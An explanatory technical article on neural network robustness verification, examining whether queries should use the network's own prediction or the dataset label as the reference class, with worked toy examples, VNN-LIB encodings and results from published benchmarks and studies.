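# Choosing the reference label in neural network robustness verification: network predictions, dataset labels and misclassified inputs

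## What a robustness verifier is asked to prove, and where the label comes in

Neural network robustness verification means proving mathematically that a network keeps giving the same answer when its input changes slightly. Most work in the field concerns image classifiers, which take the pixels of a picture and return one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Interest in the problem goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that even very accurate classifiers change their answers when images are altered too faintly for a person to notice. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, the tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing network specifications, gives the example of a handwritten 0 that a network classifies as a 5 after someone adds a little noise.

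Testing cannot rule out such failures, because even a tiny neighbourhood of one picture holds more pictures than anyone could try. A verifier is a program that reasons about the whole neighbourhood at once. It needs a *reference label*, which is the class that the network ought to give for every picture in the neighbourhood. This label can come from the network's own prediction for the unperturbed picture or from the dataset's label for it. For an accurate network, the two agree on most test pictures. They differ when the network misclassifies the picture, and a verifier can then return opposite verdicts depending on which label the query uses.

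### Scores, classes and the perturbation ball

A classifier with K classes is a function f that turns an input x into K numbers, one for each class. These numbers are the *logits*, or raw scores, and f_j(x) is the logit of class j. The *predicted class*, p(x), is the class whose logit exceeds all the others. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, but softmax preserves their order, so a proof about the predicted class can leave it out.

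The allowed perturbations form the *perturbation ball* around the unperturbed picture, which is the *centre input*. In the usual l-infinity norm, the ball of radius ε around x holds every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

This ball is a box. The Vehicle tutorial uses images of digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with ε = 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each of the 784 pixels can change by up to half a percent of the scale, independently of the rest, and the specification excludes any values outside the scale. The centre input always lies in its own ball, at distance zero, and the relation between the two choices of label depends on this.

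A network small enough to check by hand will serve as an example. It takes two numbers, a and b, and has three classes, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with these logits:

f_0 = 2a,  f_1 = 2b,  f_2 = 1

For the input u = (0.9, 0.3), the logits are 1.8, 0.6 and 1.0, so the predicted class is 0. In the ball around u with ε = 0.1, a ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 and b from 0.2 to 0.4.

### The query and its three outcomes

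A robustness query consists of a network, a centre input x, a radius ε and a reference label c. It is the following statement:

for every x′ in B(x, ε) and every class j other than c:  f_c(x′) > f_j(x′)

An input in the ball for which some inequality fails is a *counterexample*. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combines the inequalities into one number, the margin, which is the logit of the reference label minus the highest of the other logits. The query holds if the smallest margin in the ball is above zero. Robustness is one instance of the general verification problem, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes as deciding whether, for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)), where P is a condition on inputs and Q a condition on outputs. For robustness, P is the condition that x lies in the ball, and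 Q is the condition that class c has the highest logit.

A verifier's run on a query can end with a proof, a counterexample, or neither, because time ran out or the method was too coarse. The field's annual contest, VNN-COMP, scores these outcomes. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, an error or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong result.

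A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. PyRAT, one of the 2025 entrants, is complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The search can take a very long time because the general problem is NP-complete. Soundness is also limited in practice, because many solvers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. The deployed network computes with rounded floating-point numbers, so a proof about the idealised network may not hold for the running program.

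In the example network, f_0 stays between 1.6 and 2.0 over the ball around u, f_1 stays between 0.4 and 0.8, and f_2 is always 1.0. The lowest value of f_0 is above the highest value of f_1 or f_2, so the query with c = 0 holds. Much of verification is a more elaborate version of this, in which the tool computes ranges through the layers of the network and compares the output ranges.

Such a method can also fail to decide. Suppose two logits are s + 0.1 and s, where s is a hidden value that runs from 0 to 1 over the ball. The first is always larger by 0.1. But a tool that bounds each logit separately gets ranges of 0.1 to 1.1 and 0 to 1, which overlap, so it cannot tell which logit is larger unless it splits the ball into pieces or keeps track of the shared s. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, exploit this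 weakness. Some of their test networks contain pairs of units with a common input, whose difference can never be negative, although a loose approximation allows negative values.

Counterexamples usually come from an adversarial attack, a search that moves the input step by step towards a misclassification and takes less computation than a proof. Zhou and colleagues note that verifiers often run such an attack first and attempt a proof only if the attack finds nothing.

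### How VNN-LIB encodes the query

The standard file format for queries is VNN-LIB. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, describe its first version as a combination of two existing standards: ONNX, an exchange format for trained networks, and SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose logic solvers. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the second version in December 2025, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its grammar and its exact mathematical meaning. In the notation of version 2.0, and without the line that gives the version number, the query for u with reference label 0 looks like this:

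```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [3]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.4))

(assert (or (<= Y[0] Y[1])
            (<= Y[0] Y[2])))
```

The first four assertions define the ball. The last one requires class 0 to tie or lose, because a VNN-LIB solver searches for a single input that satisfies all the assertions, and the format cannot express "for all". Whoever prepares the file must therefore negate the universal statement by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. Here the property to prove is that class 0 beats both rivals throughout the ball, so the file encodes its negation, that somewhere in the ball class 1 or class 2 at least ties with class 0.

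If the solver finds such an input, the file is *satisfiable* and the input is a counterexample. If no such input exists, the file is *unsatisfiable* and the original statement is proved. Kaulen and colleagues state this convention in the VNN-COMP rules, where a specification defines what a counterexample is and robustness must be written as a disjunction over the other classes. The file above is unsatisfiable because f_0 never falls below 1.6 and neither of the other two outputs exceeds 1.0.

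Texts on VNN-LIB differ on whether the output constraints describe safe or unsafe outputs. Demarchi and colleagues use them to describe the safe region, as in their example of a cruise-control network whose suggested acceleration should stay between −3 and 1. A VNN-COMP file would instead have to assert that the acceleration leaves that range. The difference matters when reading the reference label from an existing file. Under the VNN-COMP convention, the label is the class on the smaller side of every inequality.

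The reference label is now only an index, the 0 in Y[0], and the file doesn't record where that index came from. Roy and colleagues formally define a solver's input as only the query and a model file for each network the query declares, so the solver receives neither a dataset nor the picture's correct class. The VNN-COMP organisers don't need them to check a reported counterexample either. They run the input through the network themselves and test whether the resulting scores satisfy the specification.

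The label is therefore chosen earlier, in whatever script or tool writes the files. Cordeiro and colleagues fault VNN-LIB for lacking a link to datasets and for its length, since a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines for a small picture. They discuss two higher-level languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, in which a specification can refer to a dataset directly. In the Vehicle tutorial, a function named robustAround takes an image and a label as separate arguments, and a later line supplies both from the dataset files. The tutorial's sample run shows nine completed queries per image, one for each digit other than the label. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* explains that many verifiers cannot handle an "or", so the split makes sense. The queries that reach the verifier no longer refer to the dataset.

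### Stability and robust correctness

Let y be the dataset label of the centre input x. Setting c to the predicted class p(x) gives one property, and setting it to y gives another.

*Stability* at x means that p(x′) = p(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε), so the network predicts the same class throughout the ball, whether or not that class is correct.

*Robust correctness* at x means that p(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x, ε), so the network gives every point in the ball the dataset label of x.

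The two are related in a simple way: robust correctness holds at x exactly when stability holds at x and the network classifies x correctly. To prove it, suppose first that robust correctness holds. Since x lies in its own ball, p(x) = y, so x is correctly classified. Every x′ in the ball then has p(x′) = y = p(x), which is stability. Conversely, suppose that stability holds and that p(x) = y. Then every x′ in the ball has p(x′) = p(x) = y, which is robust correctness. ∎

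The proof assumes that the label y is fixed over the ball, so it does not cover definitions that use the true class of each perturbed input. It still holds if we restrict the ball to valid pixel values, because the centre is itself a valid image.

For a correctly classified input, the dataset label and the predicted class are the same, so they give the same query. For a misclassified input, the query with the dataset label is false because the centre input is itself a counterexample, and running the network once is enough to find it. This is why benchmark builders who use dataset labels usually discard such inputs. The query with the predicted class may still be true or false, and it may be easy or hard to decide.

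To show each case with the example network, let v = (0.2, 0.8) and w = (0.2, 0.52) both have dataset label 2. The network misclassifies both as class 1.

| Input | Dataset label | Logits of classes 0, 1, 2 at the centre | Their ranges over the ball (ε = 0.1) | Query with the prediction | Query with the dataset label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = (0.9, 0.3) | 0 | 1.8, 0.6, 1.0 | 1.6 to 2.0, 0.4 to 0.8, 1.0 | c = 0: proved | c = 0: proved |
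| v = (0.2, 0.8) | 2 | 0.4, 1.6, 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.6, 1.4 to 1.8, 1.0 | c = 1: proved | c = 2: counterexample, v itself |
| w = (0.2, 0.52) | 2 | 0.4, 1.04, 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.6, 0.84 to 1.24, 1.0 | c = 1: counterexample, for instance (0.2, 0.45) | c = 2: counterexample, w itself |

In the ball around v, the logit of class 1 never drops below 1.4 and the other logits never exceed 1.0, so the network's prediction is stable but wrong throughout the ball. If the file for v contains the dataset label, class 2, its last assertion is satisfied when class 2 ties with or loses to another class, which happens at every input in the ball. If the file contains the prediction, class 1, the assertion tests class 1 instead, and no input in the ball satisfies it. The two files describe the ball identically and differ only in a few indices at the end.

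The network misclassifies the input w as class 1. At some nearby points, such as (0.2, 0.45), the logit of class 1 falls to 0.9 and the network predicts class 2, which is the dataset label of w. These points are counterexamples to stability, but the network classifies them correctly if they are judged by that label.

If c is any class other than p(x), the centre input x is itself a counterexample. A proof can therefore exist only for the predicted label, so every robustness proof from a sound verifier for such a query is a proof of stability, whatever the query's author intended. The dataset label y adds only the fact that p(x) = y, which can be checked by comparing two class numbers.

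*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024), a study of how hard these problems are in principle, gives two definitions that fit this observation. Classification robustness is defined for a given class j and holds if every input in the ball has class j. "Arbitrary" classification robustness holds if some class j meets this condition. The arbitrary version needs no label to be specified, and it is equivalent to stability because the only j that can work is the class of the centre. One can decide it by trying every class in turn or, more efficiently, by running the network on x and trying only the class it outputs. Wurm warns that this shortcut is not always available in theory, because for some activation functions it may be impossible to compute exactly which output is the largest. This difficulty does not arise with ReLU units and rational weights and inputs.

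Authors often describe one of the two properties in words and write the other in symbols. Wurm introduces classification robustness as the condition that every nearby input has the same classification as the centre, which is stability, but then gives the formula with the free class j. The Vehicle tutorial states that all images in the ball should fall into the same class, which is also stability, but its code compares them with the dataset label, which is robust correctness. Troxell and colleagues define an instance with a "correct class" y and ask whether the network classifies every input in the ball the same way as the centre, but they use y in the margin. DNNV's *Examples*, the documentation of a toolkit with its own property language, also defines local robustness as classification "to the same class". The wording and the formula are equivalent when the centre input is correctly classified,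 which the construction guarantees in Troxell and colleagues' networks, but they express different properties when it is misclassified.

### Standard and classification robustness

The literature also commonly uses a different pair of terms, which does not correspond neatly to stability and robust correctness. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares several definitions of robustness that different training methods aim for, two of which matter most here.

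*Classification robustness* is another name for robust correctness. For a dataset input x with label y, it requires class y to have the largest score at every x′ in the ball.

*Standard robustness* has no label in it. It requires that the output vector of the network move by no more than a chosen distance δ:

for every x′ in B(x, ε):  ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Like stability, this compares the network with its own output at the centre, and so a misclassified input can satisfy it. Unlike stability, it is about the scores and not about which of them is the largest. The definitions thus differ along two lines, what the network's output is held against and whether the comparison concerns the class or the scores:

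| | Reference: the network's output at the centre | Reference: the dataset label |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of classes | Stability | Robust correctness, which Casadio and colleagues call classification robustness |
| Comparison of scores | Standard robustness | The score of the true class stays above a threshold ("strong" classification robustness) |

The last entry requires the scores to be probabilities. If the probability of the true class stays above one half everywhere in the ball, no other class can score higher, so classification robustness follows. A threshold below one half does not guarantee this.

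Casadio and colleagues illustrate the difference between scores and classes with two handwritten 7s. A network gives the first a 85% probability of being a 7. If a perturbation lowers this to 83%, both standard robustness and classification robustness hold. If it lowers it to 45% and the answer becomes 9, both fail. The second image is ambiguous, and the network gives it 51%. A perturbation that raises this to 91% doesn't change the class, so classification robustness holds, but the scores change a lot and standard robustness fails. A perturbation that lowers it to 49% changes the class but hardly changes the scores, so classification robustness fails and standard robustness holds.

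The example network behaves the same way. A change of 0.1 in a or b moves a logit by at most 0.2, so with δ = 0.2, measured as the largest change in any logit, standard robustness holds at every input, including w, where stability fails. Standard robustness guarantees stability if the winning logit at the centre leads every other by more than 2δ, because it then stays ahead even if it falls by δ while a rival rises by δ. The lead at v is 0.6, which is more than 0.4, so v is stable. The lead at w is only 0.04, so standard robustness doesn't guarantee stability there.

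Casadio and colleagues measured how much the definitions can differ on real data. They trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and used the verifier Marabou to check 200 test images with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10. One network, trained to limit how fast its outputs change with its inputs, satisfied standard robustness on 100% of the images and classification robustness on 34%. Misclassified images can explain only part of that difference. A wider version of the same network had a test accuracy of 86.6%, and if the verified one was similar, wrong predictions account for about 13 of the 66 percentage points. The rest would be images that the network classified correctly but whose predicted class could change within ε without the output moving by more than δ. For the network with ordinary training, the order was reversed, with 0.5% for standard and 1.5% for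 classification robustness, so neither property implies the other.

Casadio and colleagues also recommend comparing with the network's current output rather than the true label. Their reason comes from training, where one can add a penalty for violating a robustness constraint to the usual penalty for wrong answers, with a weight on each. If the constraint refers to the true label, a network that is robust around an image but wrong about it is penalized twice, and the weight meant for robustness also affects accuracy. This is a good reason to keep the two quantities separate while tuning a trade-off between them. It is a weaker reason if one wants a guarantee of right answers, because a network that is reliably wrong should then be penalized. They also object that classification robustness is unreasonable for images close to the border between two classes, where a small perturbation perhaps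 ought to change the answer. This objection applies equally to stability, because it concerns the comparison of classes, and using the network's own prediction doesn't address it.

### Two meanings of "ground truth"

In machine learning, the "ground truth" of a picture is its correct class. Writers on verification also use the phrase for the correct verdict on a query, which is whether a counterexample exists. Kaulen and colleagues mean the verdict when they write that the ground truth of a competition instance is generally unknown beforehand. For this reason, when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must provide a valid counterexample. Zhou and colleagues use both senses. Their SoundnessBench starts from inputs with "ground-truth" classes and plants 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. The ground truth of each of these queries is therefore known, and a verifier that claims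 to prove that no counterexample exists must have a bug. They found bugs in three established verifiers this way. VeriStress-GT, a benchmark by Troxell and colleagues, supplies instances with a mathematical argument that no counterexample exists. A query can have a known verdict and still use the wrong class for the picture, as the query for v with reference label 1 does.

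## Using the network's own prediction as the label

To use a prediction label, one runs the network on the centre input, takes the class with the highest logit and writes its index into the query. This costs one evaluation of the network, far less than the proof attempt that follows. A VNN-LIB file needs the index as a fixed number, so a script has to compute it beforehand. Some property languages leave the computation to the tool. The README of DNNV, which Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces, gives this condition as its example of local robustness:

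argmax(N(x_)) == argmax(N(x))

Here N is the network, x is the centre input and x_ is any input in the ball. The specification contains no class number, so DNNV recomputes the prediction if someone retrains the network, whereas a class number stored in a file may no longer match the network's prediction.

The script must run the same network that the verifier will analyse, with the same pixel scaling. Even then, rounding can change the label. Kaulen and colleagues found that one counterexample can produce different outputs on different hardware because of rounding, so they scored the 2025 contest twice, once with zero tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. A centre input whose two highest logits are that close could get one label on the benchmark builder's machine and another on the organisers'. This should rarely matter, because such an input is unlikely to be stable in any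 ball of a useful size.

### Reasons for using the prediction

The definition of stability uses only the network, the centre input and the radius, so it also applies to unlabelled images, such as frames from a camera in service. This saves no work with MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, because both come with labels. When images have no labels, however, nobody can tell which of the resulting proofs concern correct predictions.

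A prediction label also ensures that the centre input is never a counterexample to its own query. This matters more when the network is less accurate. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, that classifies only 35.04% of images correctly. With dataset labels, about 65 of every 100 randomly drawn images would give a query that is already false at the centre input. With prediction labels, the centre input settles none of the 100 queries, so no images need to be discarded and the sample stays random.

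Benchmark builders sometimes want hard queries rather than a random sample. The TinyImageNet benchmark includes only images that the network classified correctly. To keep the queries hard, it also excludes images that an attack could break or a simple verifier could prove robust. Keeping every image makes more sense for measuring a network's robustness than for testing a verifier's limits. A query can be easy even when the centre input isn't a counterexample. If the centre lies close to the border between two classes, an attack will usually find a counterexample within seconds.

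A stronger argument for using the network's own prediction is that stability at x depends only on the network f, so correcting the label of x doesn't change it. Casadio and colleagues wanted to separate stability from correctness during training, so that a penalty for instability would not also penalize wrong answers. The same separation matters when explaining a prediction.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, look for the input features responsible for a network's output. A set of features is a robust explanation if the predicted class cannot change while those features keep their values and all the others vary by up to ε. The simplest algorithm goes through the features one at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the prediction stays the same when that feature varies along with those already allowed to vary. If the verifier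 finds a proof, the feature may vary from then on. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the feature joins the explanation. In the paper's worked example, a network for breast-cancer data with nine features and ε = 0.6, the verifier finds proofs for features 1 to 5 and 8, a counterexample for feature 6, and neither for features 7 and 9, so the explanation consists of features 6, 7 and 9.

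If the network had misdiagnosed this patient and a doctor wanted to know why, the reference label would have to be the class that the network predicted. With the dataset label, the centre input itself would be a counterexample to every query, so the explanation would include all nine features and the doctor would learn nothing from it. De Palma and colleagues call the predicted class the "true class" when they define the margin, so the phrase does not always refer to a dataset label.

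### Proofs that a wrong answer persists

A proof that uses the network's prediction as the label shows that the prediction is stable, but it doesn't show that the prediction is right. Suppose the example network from the previous section, with logits 2a, 2b and 1, classifies road signs as "give way" (class 0), "speed limit" (class 1) or "stop" (class 2). Suppose also that the input v = (0.2, 0.8) is a picture of a stop sign. The network classifies it as a speed limit sign.

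To see how far this error extends, let the ball around v grow. At radius ε, the logit of "speed limit" can fall to 1.6 − 2ε, the logit of "give way" can rise to 0.4 + 2ε, and the logit of "stop" stays at 1. "Speed limit" therefore wins everywhere in the ball as long as

1.6 − 2ε > 1  and  1.6 − 2ε > 0.4 + 2ε

Both conditions hold exactly when ε < 0.3. This limit is the *robustness radius* of v, the distance up to which the network's prediction is stable. For u = (0.9, 0.3), which the network classifies correctly, the same calculation gives the conditions 1.8 − 2ε > 1 and 1.8 − 2ε > 0.6 + 2ε, so its radius is also 0.3. A verifier would return the same result for both inputs at every ε. The proof means that under any perturbation smaller than 0.3, the sign stays correctly classified for u and misclassified for v.

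The proof for v is useful for comparing verifiers. A verifier has to bound the same three logits for v as for u, and it never receives the dataset label, so v is just as good a test of its speed, precision and soundness. The proof is also useful for studying the decision surface, the set of borders between the regions that a network assigns to different classes. The other misclassified input, w = (0.2, 0.52), has a radius of only 0.02. It lies just across a border from the right class, while v lies well inside the wrong region, so a developer might want to treat the two errors differently.

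The same proof is misleading when used to support a safety claim. If a manufacturer says it has proved its sign reader robust on a set of pictures, most people will take this to mean that the system recognises those signs under small disturbances. But the total would include the misread stop sign v. In the extreme case, a network that answers "speed limit" to every picture is stable everywhere, at any ε.

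*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by defining global robustness to require a radius above some threshold δ only for inputs whose predicted class matches that given by an oracle, a hypothetical source of the correct class for every input. No such oracle exists for the whole input space, so nobody can verify the property in that form. On a labelled test set, the dataset labels can replace the oracle, and the manufacturer can compare each prediction with its label before counting the proof.

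### How stable wrong answers are

If networks were as stable on their errors as v suggests, using predictions as labels would produce many proofs that wrong answers are stable. Liu and colleagues measured how stable errors are. They defined the robustness radius by the network's own output, so they could compute it for both correctly classified and misclassified inputs. They used ERAN, a verifier with a slow complete mode and a fast incomplete one, and found each radius by binary search between 0 and 0.256. Each step tests stability at the midpoint of the current interval, then continues with the upper half if ERAN finds a proof and the lower half if not. The search stops when the interval is shorter than 0.001.

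They began with an MNIST network small enough for the complete mode, which took 11 seconds per query. On the first 100 correctly classified test digits and the first 100 misclassified ones, the correct group had much larger radii. The incomplete mode took less than a second per query. Leaving aside the cases where it returned zero, it gave radii between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. Liu and colleagues then used it on 34 networks, 31 for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, and averaged the radii of the first ten inputs of each kind. The correctly classified inputs had the larger average on all 34. Five of the networks show the range:

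| Network | Accuracy | Mean radius, correct inputs | Mean radius, misclassified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 30 ReLU units | 95.82% | 0.0227 | 0.0056 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200 ReLU units | 97.70% | 0.0101 | 0.0054 |
| MNIST, convolutional, ReLU | 98.62% | 0.0175 | 0.0064 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, ReLU | 73.66% | 0.0017 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, tanh | 70.68% | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |

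Each average covers only ten inputs, and the gap ranges from a factor of four in the first row to 1.6 in the last. But the direction is the same in every row, and later work on larger networks found the same direction. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, defined the radius in the same way and estimated it with attacks. For ResNet18, a widely used image network with 18 layers, the median radius was 0.000891 for correct predictions and 0.000167 for wrong ones. Wrong predictions also tended to have smaller radii in two other convolutional networks, WideResNet and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

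These two kinds of measurement tend to err in opposite directions. An incomplete verifier can only understate a radius, because it may fail to prove stability that exists. An attack gives an upper bound on the radius, which may be too large because the attack can miss a closer change in the prediction. Both kinds of measurement place the misclassified inputs nearer to the decision boundary, which is reassuring.

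However, the two groups overlap, so some wrong predictions are more stable than some correct ones. Yan and Weng report an AUROC of 0.8293 for the ResNet18 radii, meaning a randomly chosen correct prediction has a larger radius than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time.

Training for robustness also makes errors more stable. Yan and Weng used the usual method, adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. For ResNet18, the median radius of correct predictions rose from 0.000891 to 0.003338, and that of wrong predictions almost tripled, from 0.000167 to 0.000491. Verification studies often use networks trained this way because they are easier to verify. If the label is the network's own prediction, some of the additional proofs will show that a wrong answer is stable.

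Yan and Weng's radius-aware training tries to give misclassified inputs a smaller robustness radius than correctly classified ones. It applies adversarial training to the training images that the network currently classifies correctly. It moves misclassified images the opposite way, in the direction that reduces the error, before computing the training loss. The training therefore tolerates a mild error if the right class is close by, so errors should end up near a decision boundary, where their small radius makes them easier to detect. Such a network could look worse if judged only by the number of stable inputs, because its errors are less stable.

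### Rejecting doubtful inputs at run time

A deployed network receives inputs without labels, so a robustness query must use the network's own prediction as the reference label. Liu and colleagues propose using the difference in radii as a safeguard. The operator picks a threshold and rejects every input whose radius is below it. Checking an input takes one call to the verifier, with ε set to the threshold and the prediction as the reference label. If the verifier returns no proof, the system discards the network's answer or passes the input to a person.

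They tried this with the convolutional MNIST network from the third row of the table above, using ERAN's incomplete mode. Each cell below gives the count for the first 100 inputs of a kind, followed by the count for 100 random ones. The last column follows from the one before it, because the system accepts an input only if ERAN has proved it stable.

| Threshold | Correct inputs rejected | Misclassified inputs rejected | Misclassified inputs proved stable |
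|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 14 | 86 / 86 |
| 0.006 | 0 / 0 | 49 / 48 | 51 / 52 |
| 0.010 | 3 / 4 | 75 / 80 | 25 / 20 |
| 0.012 | 8 / 7 | 89 / 90 | 11 / 10 |
| 0.016 | 24 / 28 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |

At 0.010, the safeguard rejects three quarters of the errors or slightly more, along with 3% or 4% of the correctly classified inputs. This may be a good trade-off for a system that can ask a person for help, but correctly classified inputs are much more common than errors. With 98.62% accuracy, the network classifies about 9,862 of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly and 138 incorrectly. If the rates for the first 100 inputs hold for the rest, the system rejects about 296 correct answers and 104 wrong ones, so nearly three in four rejections are false alarms. Among the inputs it accepts, the error rate falls from 1.38% to about 0.36%.

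The random sample of misclassified inputs is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because any two samples of 100 drawn from only 138 errors share at least 62 images.

The last column gives the number of wrong answers proved stable. A verifier that takes its reference label from the network proves about half of this network's errors stable at ε = 0.006 and none at ε = 0.016. Keeping misclassified inputs in a benchmark therefore adds proofs that a reader could mistake for favorable results at small radii, but mostly adds queries that fail at larger radii.

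The safeguard works better against deliberate attacks than against natural errors, at least on MNIST. At a threshold of 0.010, it rejected all of the first 100 adversarial examples from each of two attacks, C&W and HopSkipJump, which search for the smallest change that alters the prediction. These attacks stop soon after crossing a decision boundary, so the examples they produce are almost guaranteed to have small radii. FGSM, a cruder attack, takes a single step of fixed size and can land further inside the wrong region. With a step of 0.1, the safeguard accepted 5 of its first 100 examples. On CIFAR-10, the safeguard failed against FGSM because the adversarial examples and the correctly classified inputs had the same mean radius, 0.0017, on the ReLU network. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy.

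An attacker who knows about the threshold could also look for adversarial examples with large radii. Liu and colleagues believe that these are hard to find on an accurate network, but they report no attempt to find them. To make such an attack harder, they suggest checking whether the radii of recent inputs still follow a normal distribution. This check has a basis only on the 25 of their 34 networks where the radii of correctly classified inputs followed one.

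Calling a verifier for every input may also be too slow. Yan and Weng instead estimate the radius, without proving it. Their faster method picks a direction that should weaken the predicted class, using the prediction where an ordinary attack would use the dataset label. For each other class, it divides the predicted class's lead by the rate at which that lead shrinks along the direction. The smallest result is the estimated radius. For w in the example network, "speed limit" leads "stop" by 0.04 and the lead shrinks by 2 per unit of distance, which gives 0.02. Its lead over "give way" is 0.64 and shrinks by 4 per unit of distance, which gives 0.16. The estimate is therefore 0.02, which is exact because this network is linear. On real networks, the method was 46.5 times as fast as standard attack-based estimates and about as good at finding errors.

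Neither method can detect an error like v. With a threshold of 0.1, both would flag w, whose radius is 0.02, and accept v, whose radius is 0.3. Acceptance means that the answer is stable. The evidence above suggests that stable answers are more often right, but this is a statistical relationship, so proving that an answer is stable does not prove that it is right.

### Control commands, segmentation masks and camera positions

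For some tasks, no dataset contains the correct class. The 2022 contest included RL Benchmarks, a set about networks that control simulated systems, such as a cart balancing a pole or a spacecraft landing. According to Müller and colleagues, each query tests whether bounded sensor noise can change the network's command in one state of the system. Many states have more than one acceptable command, and nobody has recorded a correct one, so the network's own command is the obvious reference.

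Proving that noise won't change a network's decision to steer left doesn't show that steering left is safe, since there may be a wall there. Where engineers can say which commands are acceptable, they can write that into the verification query instead of using a reference label from the network or a dataset. The ACAS Xu benchmark does this with ten properties for a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

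Segmentation is a less clear case. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, producing a map called a mask. Each pixel has a correct class, but requiring every pixel to keep its class would be too strict. The Carvana UNet benchmark, which two engineers at the car maker Changan proposed for the same contest, uses a mask produced by a model as the reference and lets some pixels differ from it. Its pictures show cars and measure 31 by 47 pixels, or 1,457 in all. The network receives the three colour channels and the mask as a fourth, and outputs the number of pixels on which its own segmentation agrees with the mask. The property is that this number stays above 1,314, about 90% of the pixels, when the input changes by up to 1/255 or 3/255. Up to 142 pixels may therefore differ from the mask.

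Müller and colleagues don't say which model produced the mask. If it was the network under test, its prediction at the centre of the input region matches the mask on all 1,457 pixels, and the query is a tolerant form of stability. If it was another model, the mask serves as a machine-generated dataset label. The proposers also selected pictures by accuracy, drawing 16 for verification from 52 on which the first of their two networks predicted 98.8% of the pixels correctly and 44 on which the second reached 99%.

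This selection limits how much the choice of reference can matter. If the mask is the first network's own output and the 98.8% refers to agreement with the dataset's mask, the two masks differ on at most 17 pixels. A proof that at least 1,315 pixels always match the network's mask then implies that at least 1,298, or 89%, always match the dataset's. If the network segmented a picture badly, we would learn little about the car from the same proof.

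In the MetaRoom benchmark, the reference label is the class at the unmoved camera position. The *MetaRoom Dataset* contains indoor objects with dense three-dimensional point clouds, which can be used to compute how an object looks from different camera positions. The contest version has 20 classes and two convolutional networks, and it lets the camera shift along one axis or turn around another by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The lowest and highest values that each pixel takes during the movement are the limits of the input set, which is a box like the perturbation ball but with a different width for each pixel. The box also contains images that no camera position would produce, so a proof covers more than the movement, and a counterexample may not correspond to any real view. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*,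 which uses the same dataset, presents this kind of bound as the first guarantee against camera motion that is deterministic rather than probabilistic.

Kaulen and colleagues describe MetaRoom's output condition as the classification label at the origin of the camera movement. This could mean the network's prediction for the unmoved view or the object's recorded class. They add that the networks predict correctly at these origins, in which case both readings give the same query. MetaRoom is therefore an example of a prediction label only in its wording. The choice would matter only for a view that the network misclassified before the camera moved.

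### How common prediction labels are

The available counts don't show that prediction labels are the usual choice in contests. König, Bosman and colleagues, in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, found that seven of the nine benchmarks in the 2021 contest tested the robustness of image classifiers. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, counted six of twelve for 2022, which makes 13 of 21 over the two years. Both works describe these benchmarks as random sets of images, excluding those the network misclassified.

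The contest's own descriptions only partly support this. For 2022, Müller and colleagues mention correct classification for four of the six image benchmarks (Large ResNets, Oval21, SRI ResNet and MNIST FC), but not for Cifar Bias Field or VGGNet16. Where the builders removed misclassified images, they evidently wanted their proofs to be about correct answers, but the filter doesn't show whether the script copied the prediction or the dataset label into the file, because the two are the same for the remaining images.

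Two of the twelve benchmarks from 2022, RL Benchmarks and Carvana UNet, take their reference from a model's output, which for Carvana UNet is a mask. Some later benchmarks can't be classed simply as using a model's output or a dataset label. In the 2025 contest, a benchmark for the object detector YOLO requires that at least one detection still shows "the same object" after the perturbation, which could mean the object in the network's first detection or the one in the dataset. In safeNLP, a benchmark for sentence classifiers, the reference label for every query is the positive class, because its builders drew each box around variants of a positive sentence.

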